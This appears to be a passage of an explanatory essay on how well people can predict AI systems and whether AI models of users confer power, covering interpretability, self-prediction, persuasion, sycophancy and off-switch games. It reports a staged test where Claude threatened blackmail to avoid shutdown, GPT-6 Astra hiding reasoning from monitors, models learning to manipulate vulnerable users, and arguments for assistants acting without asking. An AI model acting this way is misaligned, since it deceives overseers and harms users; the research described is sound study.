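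Someone with the lens can therefore say, fairly often, what would happen if part of the model's reasoning were different. The method is less reliable when the same swap is used across several kinds of question, such as a country's capital and its language. Only 76 of 192 such attempts gave the expected answer, and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps worked best between countries and badly between number words.

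Much of what the model does also bypasses these patterns, which account for less than a tenth of the variation in its activations. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" inside the model with the one for "French". The model then named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello", but when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The lens had shown "Spanish" in every case, so researchers cannot tell from seeing a word there whether the model is using it.

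Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict which tasks will depend on these patterns. They also do not claim that the lens would catch every harmful plan, since a habit reinforced enough in training might bypass the patterns, as Spanish grammar does. A list such as "spider, legs, eight" also does not show how the model relates the three.

Anthropic invited outside scientists to comment on the work. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache write that swapping the contents of a mind in this way remains a dream in their field. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internals of language models, reproduced the main results on an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He expects the lens to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses, and expects it to raise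 many false alarms and miss some important things.

One use of the lens shows why developers' predictions can go wrong even after careful testing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model never blackmailed him, but before it had written anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed patterns like these, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. This suggests that a developer who had seen only the original test results would have been too confident. It doesn't show how often the model would blackmail a real executive, because the suppression may have disturbed the model in other ways.

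### Asking the system

People could understand AI systems much more easily if they could ask a system what it is going to do. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this on nine evaluations of behaviour, with twelve entries from six AI companies (some were the same model with and without written reasoning). One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. The rate differs between subjects, so a model that can predict its own behaviour should be able to say in which subjects it abandons correct answers more often. The study compared the predicted rates with the measured ones.

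| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, after seeing its own results in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The same, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the items | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the items | 0.35 |
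| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A description alone gave almost no useful information. The test items helped, but the models did no better when the question was about themselves than when it was about AI agents in general, so their answers seem to come from general knowledge of how AI systems behave. The most advanced models were not detectably better at predicting themselves, and asking about "you" instead of a typical agent made the answers more flattering. The students' forecasts of their own daffodil purchases were similarly biased.

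Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed that behaviour, so the trained model was partly describing how it had behaved before.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) reports evidence on the other side. Models were asked to predict such things as the fifth word of their own answer, or which side they would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning it through. On average, they predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). The two findings are compatible, because a model may have information about the answer it is about to produce without having any about how often it gives in to pressure. But predicting the fifth word does little for users, who can wait for the answer. They need predictions about situations they can't safely try out, and self-reports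 are weakest there.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can also be wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one and left out the two paths it had used. The J-lens may help explain why some reports are better than others. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted the "lightning" pattern and asked the model whether it had noticed an implanted thought, it reported lightning. Models can apparently report some of what the lens shows, but much of their routine processing is inaccessible to them.

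### Written reasoning that shows less

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers call this text the *chain of thought*. It is often the best available record of why a system did something. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research led an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack and wrote that the work would have been much harder without the chain of thought, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

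OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model's safety documentation, as quoted by Gizmodo, reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", meaning that someone who reads the model's reasoning is less able to tell what it is doing.

In more than 13,000 tasks, OpenAI instructed models to change how they wrote their reasoning. A model that can do this on request could also leave out whatever would alarm a reader. *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent and Astra 60.9 percent. In some tests, Astra also wrote less after being told about a monitor, and some of its successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

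OpenAI says that these results come largely from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, so they do not show that Astra routinely hides its plans. The company also says it has seen no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. But according to The Stack, Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wrote that he was deeply worried by the trend because this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now". The trend may be continuing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as finding that the later GPT-6.2 Astra evades such monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

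### Will the gap close?

History gives good reason to think the gap is temporary. Vane eventually explained how aspirin works, and physicists explained the steam engine. AI researchers can inspect their systems and repeat experiments on them far more easily than Vane could with a patient. Their tools are also getting easier to build. Nanda found that one of them, the J-lens, seems to work well even when he builds it from only ten short texts.

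Developers have also given up some transparency by choice. The Russian business magazine Инк describes an OpenAI study that traces the decline in written reasoning partly to design decisions, training methods and the wish to save computing power. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and it is easier to monitor but costs more to run. A company could choose to pay more for that transparency.

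The gap may be growing because AI systems keep changing. Aspirin stayed the same long enough for Vane to explain it, but AI companies replace their models every few months. An explanation of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers may not apply to the model that people use a year later. More capable models may also be better at recognising tests, which would make test results a less reliable guide to how they behave in ordinary use. Bensinger reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said at Astra's launch that understanding exactly what models can do gets harder as they become more capable.

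How serious this is depends on how much of what people learn about one model applies to the next. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that the amount varies a lot by behaviour. Other models' results predicted very well when a model would game its measure of success instead of doing the task (0.89), but they were useless for predicting results on one test of whether agents break the policies they are supposed to follow (−0.09).

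A simple count of correct predictions could not decide between the two views. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. Someone who always predicts success will be wrong 10 times, and a user who knows the chatbot a little might be wrong 6 times. Her skill is the share of those errors that she avoids:

1 − 6/10 = 0.4.

Suppose the next model answers 98 correctly. Always predicting success is wrong twice, and if the user is also wrong twice, her skill is 1 − 2/2 = 0. She makes 98 correct predictions instead of 94, but she no longer does better than she would by always predicting success. Someone could cite her results as evidence that people understand AI better, because her accuracy rose, or that they understand it less, because her skill fell.

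A better measurement would track how well people predict models' behaviour over several generations. Users, developers and outside researchers would each spend the same number of weeks with a new model, then make sealed predictions about how it will handle unfamiliar tasks and how its behaviour will change after a specified alteration. The tasks would have to be hard enough that each model fails at a similar rate, and close enough to ordinary use that the model doesn't behave as it would in a test. The gap is closing if predictions improve from one generation to the next, and growing with capability if they get worse.

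To settle premise 4, researchers would also have to score the systems' predictions about their users in the same way. The digital-twin studies have begun to score such predictions, and they suggest that current systems are not very good at predicting individual users. Even if users predict chatbots badly, the difference in accuracy may be smaller than the argument assumes.

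## Does knowing a person give power over them?

In some situations, even a slightly more accurate model of someone is worth money. Premise 5 is that the side with the better model of the other can steer the outcome of an interaction. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, helps show when this is true.

### Guessing a coin

In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then show it. If the coins match, Tom wins £1 from Ruth. If they don't, Ruth wins £1 from Tom. Suppose Tom predicts Ruth's choice correctly with probability *p*. His average gain per round is

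*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1.

If he is right half the time, he gains nothing. At 60 percent he gains 20 pence a round, and if he is always right he gains the full pound.

In the early 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a machine that played this game against people. It looked for patterns in their play, such as a tendency to switch sides after losing. It won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53.3 percent. At £1 a round, it would have gained an average of about 6.5 pence per round. It gained this edge with no information about the players except how they had just played.

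But Ruth can protect herself completely by tossing her coin and playing whatever comes up. Nobody can then predict her more than half the time, so on average she loses nothing, however much Tom knows about her. She doesn't need to understand Tom to do this. If she does understand him well enough to work out his next guess, she can choose the other side and win his money.

This defence is not much use outside games. Someone who chooses a doctor or a savings account by tossing a coin gives up the benefit of choosing. A chatbot user who wants advice that suits her has to reveal something about herself.

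Matching pennies also assumes that the players' interests conflict. Suppose instead that both players win £1 when the coins match and both lose £1 when they don't. Tom's skill at predicting Ruth now earns each of them 2*p* − 1. Two friends who lose each other in a crowd are in this position, and both benefit if one can guess where the other will wait.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Unlike Tom, who never tells Ruth anything, a chatbot influences people mainly through what it tells them. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) analysed how far one person can steer another just by choosing what information she gets. The title refers to Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a probability given new evidence.

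In their main example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The judge wants to reach correct verdicts and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone and is right in 70 cases out of 100.

The prosecutor decides which tests to order and which witnesses to question, but the law requires him to report the full result. If his investigation settled every case, the judge would convict only the 30 guilty defendants. He does better with a less precise investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The probability that an incriminated defendant is guilty is then

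30 / (30 + 30) = 50 percent,

which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 people, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

| Investigation | Convictions per 100 defendants | Correct verdicts per 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 70 |
| One that settles every case | 30 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's best choice | 60 | 70 |

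The prosecutor steers the judge but leaves her no worse off than she was with no information. Without it, she would have acquitted everyone. Now she convicts 30 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones, so she gets the same number of verdicts right. In general, a rational person who knows where her information comes from can't expect to lose by it, because she could always ignore it. The innocent defendants who are convicted do lose, although they had no part in the exchange.

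The prosecutor's success depends on knowing how sure the judge needs to be to convict. If he thinks she might require 60 percent certainty, he plays it safe with an investigation that incriminates the 30 guilty people and only 20 innocent ones, so that 60 percent of those incriminated are guilty. If she would have convicted at 50 percent, she benefits from his uncertainty about her, because she now convicts 50 people and gets 80 verdicts right instead of 70. If he instead designs the investigation for a judge who needs 50 percent when she needs 60, he gets no convictions.

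This is probably the best theoretical support for premise 5. Although the judge reasons perfectly, a more accurate model of her still lets the prosecutor keep all the benefit of the evidence.

This result assumes that the judge knows exactly what kind of investigation the prosecutor chose, and that the prosecutor can't hide or distort what it finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that these assumptions are realistic in some settings. For example, major medical journals only consider clinical trials that researchers registered before enrolling any patients. But the assumptions often don't hold for real people. A chatbot user, for instance, rarely knows what other answers the chatbot could have given her, or why it gave this one.

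In theory, that should make her harder to steer, because a rational person is wary of a message if she can't see how the sender chose it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender gains at least as much in their setting as in other forms of communication with a rational receiver. But people are often not wary enough. Suppose the prosecutor is free to lie and the judge believes whatever he reports. He reports that all 100 defendants are guilty, so she convicts them all and is right only 30 times, far less often than if she had no information.

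The lying prosecutor uses *manipulation*, which is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. The honest prosecutor informs the judge, but only as far as it serves his own purpose. Many real cases are harder to classify. A salesman might mention only a car's good points, all of them true. He informs a customer who wonders what he has left out, but exploits one who doesn't. A system with a good user model might be able to tell which kind of customer it is dealing with.

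### Steering choices in the laboratory

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested whether a program could steer real people. In one game, participants repeatedly chose between a left and a right square, and saw either a smiling face worth one cent or a sad face. Before each choice, the program set which squares would pay, aiming to make people choose one particular square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't simply assign more rewards to the target.

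The researchers first trained a neural network on the choices of 484 people who had played an ordinary version of the game, until it could predict a player's next choice. Then they let the steering program practise on this simulated player and rewarded it each time the player chose the target. When 157 new people played against the finished program, they chose the target 70 percent of the time. Both sides had the same number of rewards, so one might have expected 50 percent.

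The program worked mainly by timing rewards. It put them on the target when the player was likely to choose it, and on the other square when she was unlikely to choose that one, so she seldom saw the rewards there. In simulations, it also exploited players' tendency to return to the target after trying the other square and getting nothing. It then put a reward on the square the player had just left.

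An accurate model of how people choose seems to have mattered a lot. The program trained on human choices steered the simulated human player to the target 76 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for a program that had practised on a standard learning algorithm. The program learned a human model, because its training data came from other people. It also tracked each player's choices during the game, which is a simple user model.

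In another game, participants had to press a key whenever they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The program chose the order of the shapes without any information about the person playing. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. A model of people in general can therefore be enough to influence them a little. The two games are too different to show how much following each player helped the program in the first one.

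Dezfouli and colleagues also had people play ten rounds of a trust game. In each round, a participant received 20 units of money and could hand some of it to the program. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the program decided how much to give back. A version trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, cut repayments sharply once people trusted it, and paid back nothing in the last round. Another version, trained the same way but with the goal of making the two sides' earnings equal, left a smaller gap between them than random repayments did. Both versions were trained on the same model of how people respond.

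The players had very little protection in these games because they had no second source of information and, with only pennies at stake, little reason to be careful. Few systems outside a laboratory have this much control over what a person sees, although an app that chooses every video someone watches may come close.

### Does a persuader gain from knowing the individual?

People usually have opinions and other sources of information before anyone tries to change their minds about politics or a purchase. *AI Already Knows Us Too Well* (Nautilus, 2025), an essay by the director of a university centre on AI and the mind, argues that chatbots can influence them anyway. It claims that a chatbot works out a user's personality from past conversations, adapts its language to that personality, and leads people with similar personalities to similar conclusions, even if nobody designed it to. The evidence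 is mostly the many chat transcripts that worried users have emailed to the author. These can't show what happens to typical users, or separate the effect of a personality profile from that of a chatbot that agrees with everyone.

Researchers can test whether knowing a person gives power over them by giving a persuader information about some people and withholding it for others. Sandra Matz and colleagues reported a similar test in 2017, using Facebook advertisements that reached more than 3.5 million people. For example, they used Likes to find people who were probably extraverted or introverted, and wrote an advertisement for each group. Advertisements that matched the audience's personality got up to 40 percent more clicks and up to 50 percent more purchases than those that didn't. Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook's own software chooses who within an audience sees an advertisement,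 so the people who saw different versions may have differed in other ways.

Francesco Salvi and colleagues ran a cleaner test, published in 2025. They had 900 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received a few facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, participants' odds of agreeing more with its side afterwards were 81 percent higher than with a human opponent who lacked the facts. Without them, GPT-4 was not measurably more persuasive than a human. Human opponents who got the facts did not clearly benefit from them.

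Taken at face value, this is strong evidence that knowing a person gives a persuader power over them. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 26 to 161 percent. And even when one result is clearly above zero and another is not, the difference between them may be due to chance.

In a much larger set of experiments in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Tailoring the conversation to the individual moved opinions by less than one additional percentage point. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and the choice of instructions made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Instructions to supply plenty of facts and evidence worked best.

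The larger experiments deserve more weight, if only because small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they find. However, both groups gave their persuaders little information about each person. The digital-twin studies suggest that a few demographic facts barely improve a model's predictions of someone's answers, so it isn't surprising if they barely improve its arguments. Neither result is much evidence about how well a chatbot could persuade someone it has talked to every day for a year.

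### Why the debaters lost

If personalisation adds so little, something else must make AI systems persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by comparing AI systems with increasingly skilled people. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted about a non-political topic.

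The debaters who served as human persuaders had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

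| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI, in the studies with the public and the debaters | 13.9 |

When the AI had to write messages of human length at human speed, its advantage disappeared and it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Normally it answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. The limits also cut the checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted the size of the shift very closely.

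This suggests that the AI won mostly because it could supply so much material so quickly. Its instructions were to provide information. Among the human persuaders, those who said they relied mainly on stories, on their partner's values or on careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. If persuasive power came mainly from knowing the individual, one would expect these approaches to have an advantage. However, this was not a controlled comparison, because the persuaders chose their own approach.

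Making many claims may also partly replace knowing the individual. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that more claims might work because they are more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing. A friend who knows that a man worries about his mother's care might change his mind on immigration with one sentence about nurses. A persuader who doesn't know this can give him 37 reasons and may include that one by luck.

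Participants were bad at checking what they read. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had made things up, with a correlation of 0.05. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Giving a reader claims faster than she can assess them comes close to bypassing her judgement. But opinions that people change without much thought usually change back quickly, and the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders' did.

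The effects faded. Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. In a separate test with real money, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

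### Flattery that nobody intended

In all of these experiments, someone had told the system to persuade people. A chatbot can also influence its users because of how its developers trained it, even if nobody wanted that influence.

When developers train a chatbot on people's ratings, they usually train a scoring program to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the chatbot to score higher. This works well if people prefer good answers. But in 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined a large collection of such preferences and found that people were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's views. Researchers call the chatbot's resulting tendency to flatter or agree with users *sycophancy*.

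Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose half of a chatbot's draft answers flatter the user, and the scoring program rates these slightly higher than equally good honest ones. If training favours the highest-scoring of four drafts, an honest draft wins only when all four are honest, which happens with probability (1/2)⁴, or about 6 percent. The chatbot therefore learns to flatter about 94 percent of the time. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting it or the chatbot planning it. Whether the result counts as manipulation depends on how the influence works, not on whether anyone intended it.

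Something like this seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have weakened other signals that had limited flattery.

Flattery can also affect what people do. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also rated sycophantic answers as better and trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, which gives developers a commercial reason to keep chatbots sycophantic.

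None of this requires a detailed model of the user. Users often say what they believe, and a chatbot can agree with whatever it has just read. But knowledge of the individual could make things worse, as Marcus Williams and colleagues showed in 2024. They trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom gave positive feedback when manipulated. In one conversation, a model playing a therapist told a fictional recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through his working week. Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable, models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the others normally.

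This is the clearest case here of information about a particular user causing harm. It would also be hard to catch, because a developer who tested the chatbot on typical users would find nothing wrong. However, the users were simulated, and real training combines feedback with many other signals.

### One week of conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm of this kind in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Because transcripts rarely show what someone values or what she does afterwards, the researchers mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, a conversation's potential to lead to one of these outcomes.

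A language model rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe". The most common severe problem was potential distortion of the user's beliefs, for example when Claude confirmed a delusion. It occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations (about 1 in 1,300). At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. The severe forms of the other two problems were rarer, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations.

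The rates depended heavily on the subject. If moderate cases are included, about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had some disempowerment potential, compared with about 5 percent of those about health and less than 1 percent of those about software development.

The researchers found signs of actual distortion less often. In 0.048 percent of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users then acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In another 0.018 percent, users had typically sent messages Claude wrote for them and regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, since many people who regret taking a chatbot's advice won't tell it.

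Claude more often misled people by agreeing emphatically with something they already suspected, and they built on its agreement. It rarely misled them by making things up. Users also asked for moral verdicts on their partners and for exact words to send them. It is hard to say that the side with the better understanding of the other is steering the outcome here. When a woman suspects that her colleagues are spying on her and the chatbot keeps confirming it, she is leading the conversation. She ends up with less control over her life, although no one else has gained control over it.

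Users' ratings would not have revealed the problem. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. The share was below average only when users had acted on the chatbot's words or judgements, and these users often regretted doing so.

Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's scoring programs on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 drafts, the share of disempowering answers changed little. Choosing answers by the program's scores did not favour disempowering ones as strongly as the user ratings might suggest, but it did not reduce them much either.

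The study covers only one company's chatbot and looks at conversations one at a time, so it could miss a dependence that builds up over months. Claude itself did the rating. Its rating was within one level of a human's in more than 95 percent of test cases, but that is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show what the same people would have believed if they had talked to a friend or searched the web. And it didn't measure how much Claude knew about each user, which a direct test of premise 5 would require.

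Its definition is also narrower than some critics of AI would like. Sharma and colleagues don't count the loss of a skill as disempowerment unless people need the skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. By this standard, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered, and Harari's driver who no longer knows her own city may not be either.

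### What turns knowledge into power

Premise 5 is too strong. Knowing a person often gives no power over her, and it is possible to have such power while knowing very little about her as an individual, as the fast-writing AI persuaders did. A user model gives a system or its deployer power over the user only if three other conditions are met.

A system's knowledge of its user gives it power over them only if its aim differs from theirs. A doctor may know far more about a patient's body than he does, and this is good for him as long as she wants him to get well. A shop's chatbot may serve a customer well until the best coat for her is one that another shop sells. Training that rewards approval is enough to create a different aim, even without conscious intent, because what a user approves of today is usually, but not always, good for her.

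The system also needs a way to influence the person. The program that predicted personality from Facebook Likes could not affect anyone by itself. It became useful to advertisers only because Facebook let them show different things to different people. A chatbot has both the information and a way to use it, because it answers a user in the same conversation that reveals what she is like.

Finally, the user must be unable to check what the system tells her and unable to leave. If the judge could order her own tests, she could get all 100 verdicts right regardless of what the prosecutor knew about her. Ruth can stop playing when she notices that she keeps losing. But a person can't use these defences if she has no reason to suspect anything. The participants who couldn't tell false claims from true ones had no such reason, and neither did the users who gave a thumbs-up to conversations that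 had misled them.

Leaving a tool also gets harder as its model of the user improves. A woman who has used the same chatbot for three years gets better advice from it than she would from a new one, because it already has information about her job, health and family. That same information could also give the chatbot power over her.

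## Whether AI systems should model people at all

Developers could keep a chatbot from gaining power over its users by building it so that it can't model them, or people in general. Some AI safety researchers have proposed this for advanced systems. Others think such a system would be nearly useless, and dangerous in a different way, because it could do only what people literally asked for.

### Doing what people mean

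Literal obedience often goes wrong. The 2022 Quanta Magazine column *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes a programmer who wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised front-bumper collisions. The vacuum cleaner began to drive backwards all the time, whereas a human cleaner would have known why he was asking.

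Programmers had been working on a small version of this problem since the 1960s. According to Xerox's *Interlisp Reference Manual* (1983), Warren Teitelman introduced DWIM ("Do What I Mean") in 1968. When a programmer typed something the computer didn't recognise, DWIM looked for a similar command that would make sense. Later Interlisp documentation gives the example of a user who types PRETTYPRNT. DWIM searches the functions she often uses, finds PRETTYPRINT, reports the correction and runs it. Two people could therefore make the same typing error and get different corrections, so DWIM had a simple user model. The Quanta columnist used a later version and found that it worked surprisingly often.

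But DWIM could also guess wrong. *DWIM*, an entry in a dictionary of programmers' slang, explains that Teitelman wrote it to fix his own typing errors, and that it often miscorrected those of people who typed differently. A colleague at Xerox's research centre once typed `delete *$` to remove old backup files, whose names ended in a dollar sign. There weren't any, so DWIM treated the command as `delete *`, which deletes everything. He stopped it after it had deleted about six files, according to FOLDOC's *DWIM*. A computer that followed the command literally would have reported that it had found no such files.

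### A tool that only shows plans

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested a way to get useful advice from an advanced AI system without giving it goals. His text, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, uses the example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but doesn't try to achieve anything. It displays a route, which the driver can follow or ignore. Karnofsky thought a much more capable "tool AI" could work the same way. It would predict the results of many possible actions, score them by what the user had asked for, and display the best one with its likely consequences.

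Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute Karnofsky was criticising, replied that explaining a plan is much harder than drawing a route. If a chess computer recommends moving a pawn and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible moves. The computer has to leave out nearly all of it to give her a usable answer, and it has to predict what she will understand to decide what to leave out. Yudkowsky said that "describe the consequences to the user" would, in mathematical terms, become something like "bring the user's beliefs about the consequences closer to reality". A program that does this has a model of the user and chooses its explanations by their effect on her.

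One of Yudkowsky's readers gave an example of what could go wrong. A man asks how to get rid of his disease as cheaply as possible. The system answers that he can't, that he will soon die, and that this report is 99.999 percent reliable. In despair, he kills himself. His death eliminates the disease at no cost, and the prediction proves correct only because he read it. Scoring the tool on results instead of accuracy wouldn't solve the problem, because the tool might then give users false answers that lead them to do what it scores as best.

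*What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent", if we taboo the words?* defends Karnofsky's idea by separating choosing an answer from choosing how to present it. A medical tool could pick the treatment that works best, and a separate, fixed program could show it to everyone in the same format, so no part of the system would choose words for their effect on a particular patient.

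This defence seems right for Google Maps, where a line on a map is enough. It is less convincing for plans that users can't check for themselves, which are the plans they would most want from an advanced system. The defence may show that a tool AI can do without a user model, but even a tool with a fixed display still needs a human model, if only the programmer's idea of what people can follow.

Developers have since built systems that act instead. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that systems limited to giving advice will be less capable and less valuable than ones that act on their own. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the website of a book on AI risk, adds that AI companies want agents because their customers do. Yudkowsky's point about explanations applies to both kinds of system, since an agent that reports to its user also has to choose what to tell her.

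### When to ask the user

A system that acts for its user needs to know when to let her stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a robot that aims only to benefit a human but is unsure what would benefit her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide.

Suppose an assistant is thinking of booking a holiday for its user. The booking would be worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the assistant books without asking, the average value is

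0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

Switching itself off is worth 0. If the assistant asks a user who never makes mistakes, she approves the booking only when it is good for her, so the average value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Asking is better because her answer gives the assistant information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with this aim never loses by deferring to a faultless human. It gains by deferring whenever it thinks its action could turn out either good or bad, however confident it is.

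But real users make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, asking is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

This is more than 2 only while *e* is below 0.4. The assistant would be wrong 40 percent of the time if it booked without asking, so in this example it defers as long as the user is wrong less often than that. If it were 95 percent sure that the booking was good, it would defer only to a user who was wrong less than 5 percent of the time.

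This is a problem if premise 3 is true. The more a system trusts its own model over the user's judgement, the less reason it has to let her stop it. Sometimes that is desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. But a system that overestimates the accuracy of its model might treat a competent adult the same way.

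The fixed error rate simplifies the arithmetic, but people usually take more care when more is at stake. In *The Off-Switch Game*, the human makes most of her mistakes when the choice hardly matters, which gives the robot more reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to represent a system's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident system will be hard to correct and an underconfident one won't be very useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human isn't fully rational, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

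### Why a helpful system might still not ask

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that even accurate uncertainty may not be enough to make an assistant ask its user. In one of his examples, an assistant called Rob thinks that a hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking it without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob should ask. But Rob might mishear her. If he confused her "yes" and "no" more than about 1.2 percent of the time, he would do better to book without asking. Neth also notes that a very cautious system may prefer not to learn something if the information could mislead it. Like most work on the off-switch game, his example assumes that asking places no burden on the user. In the holiday example, asking a user who never makes mistakes gains only 4, so the assistant shouldn't ask if the burden of the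 interruption would outweigh that gain.

A system may also know things that its user doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example about deleting files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, while the assistant knows whether its code is of the old or new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

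| | Old code | New code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks permission but can't tell the user whether its code is old or new. A user with version 1.0 refuses, because the code would be worth −1 to her on average. A user with version 2.0 approves, because it would be worth +2. The average value over all four cases is 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So under the best policy the assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational and the assistant's only goal is to help her.

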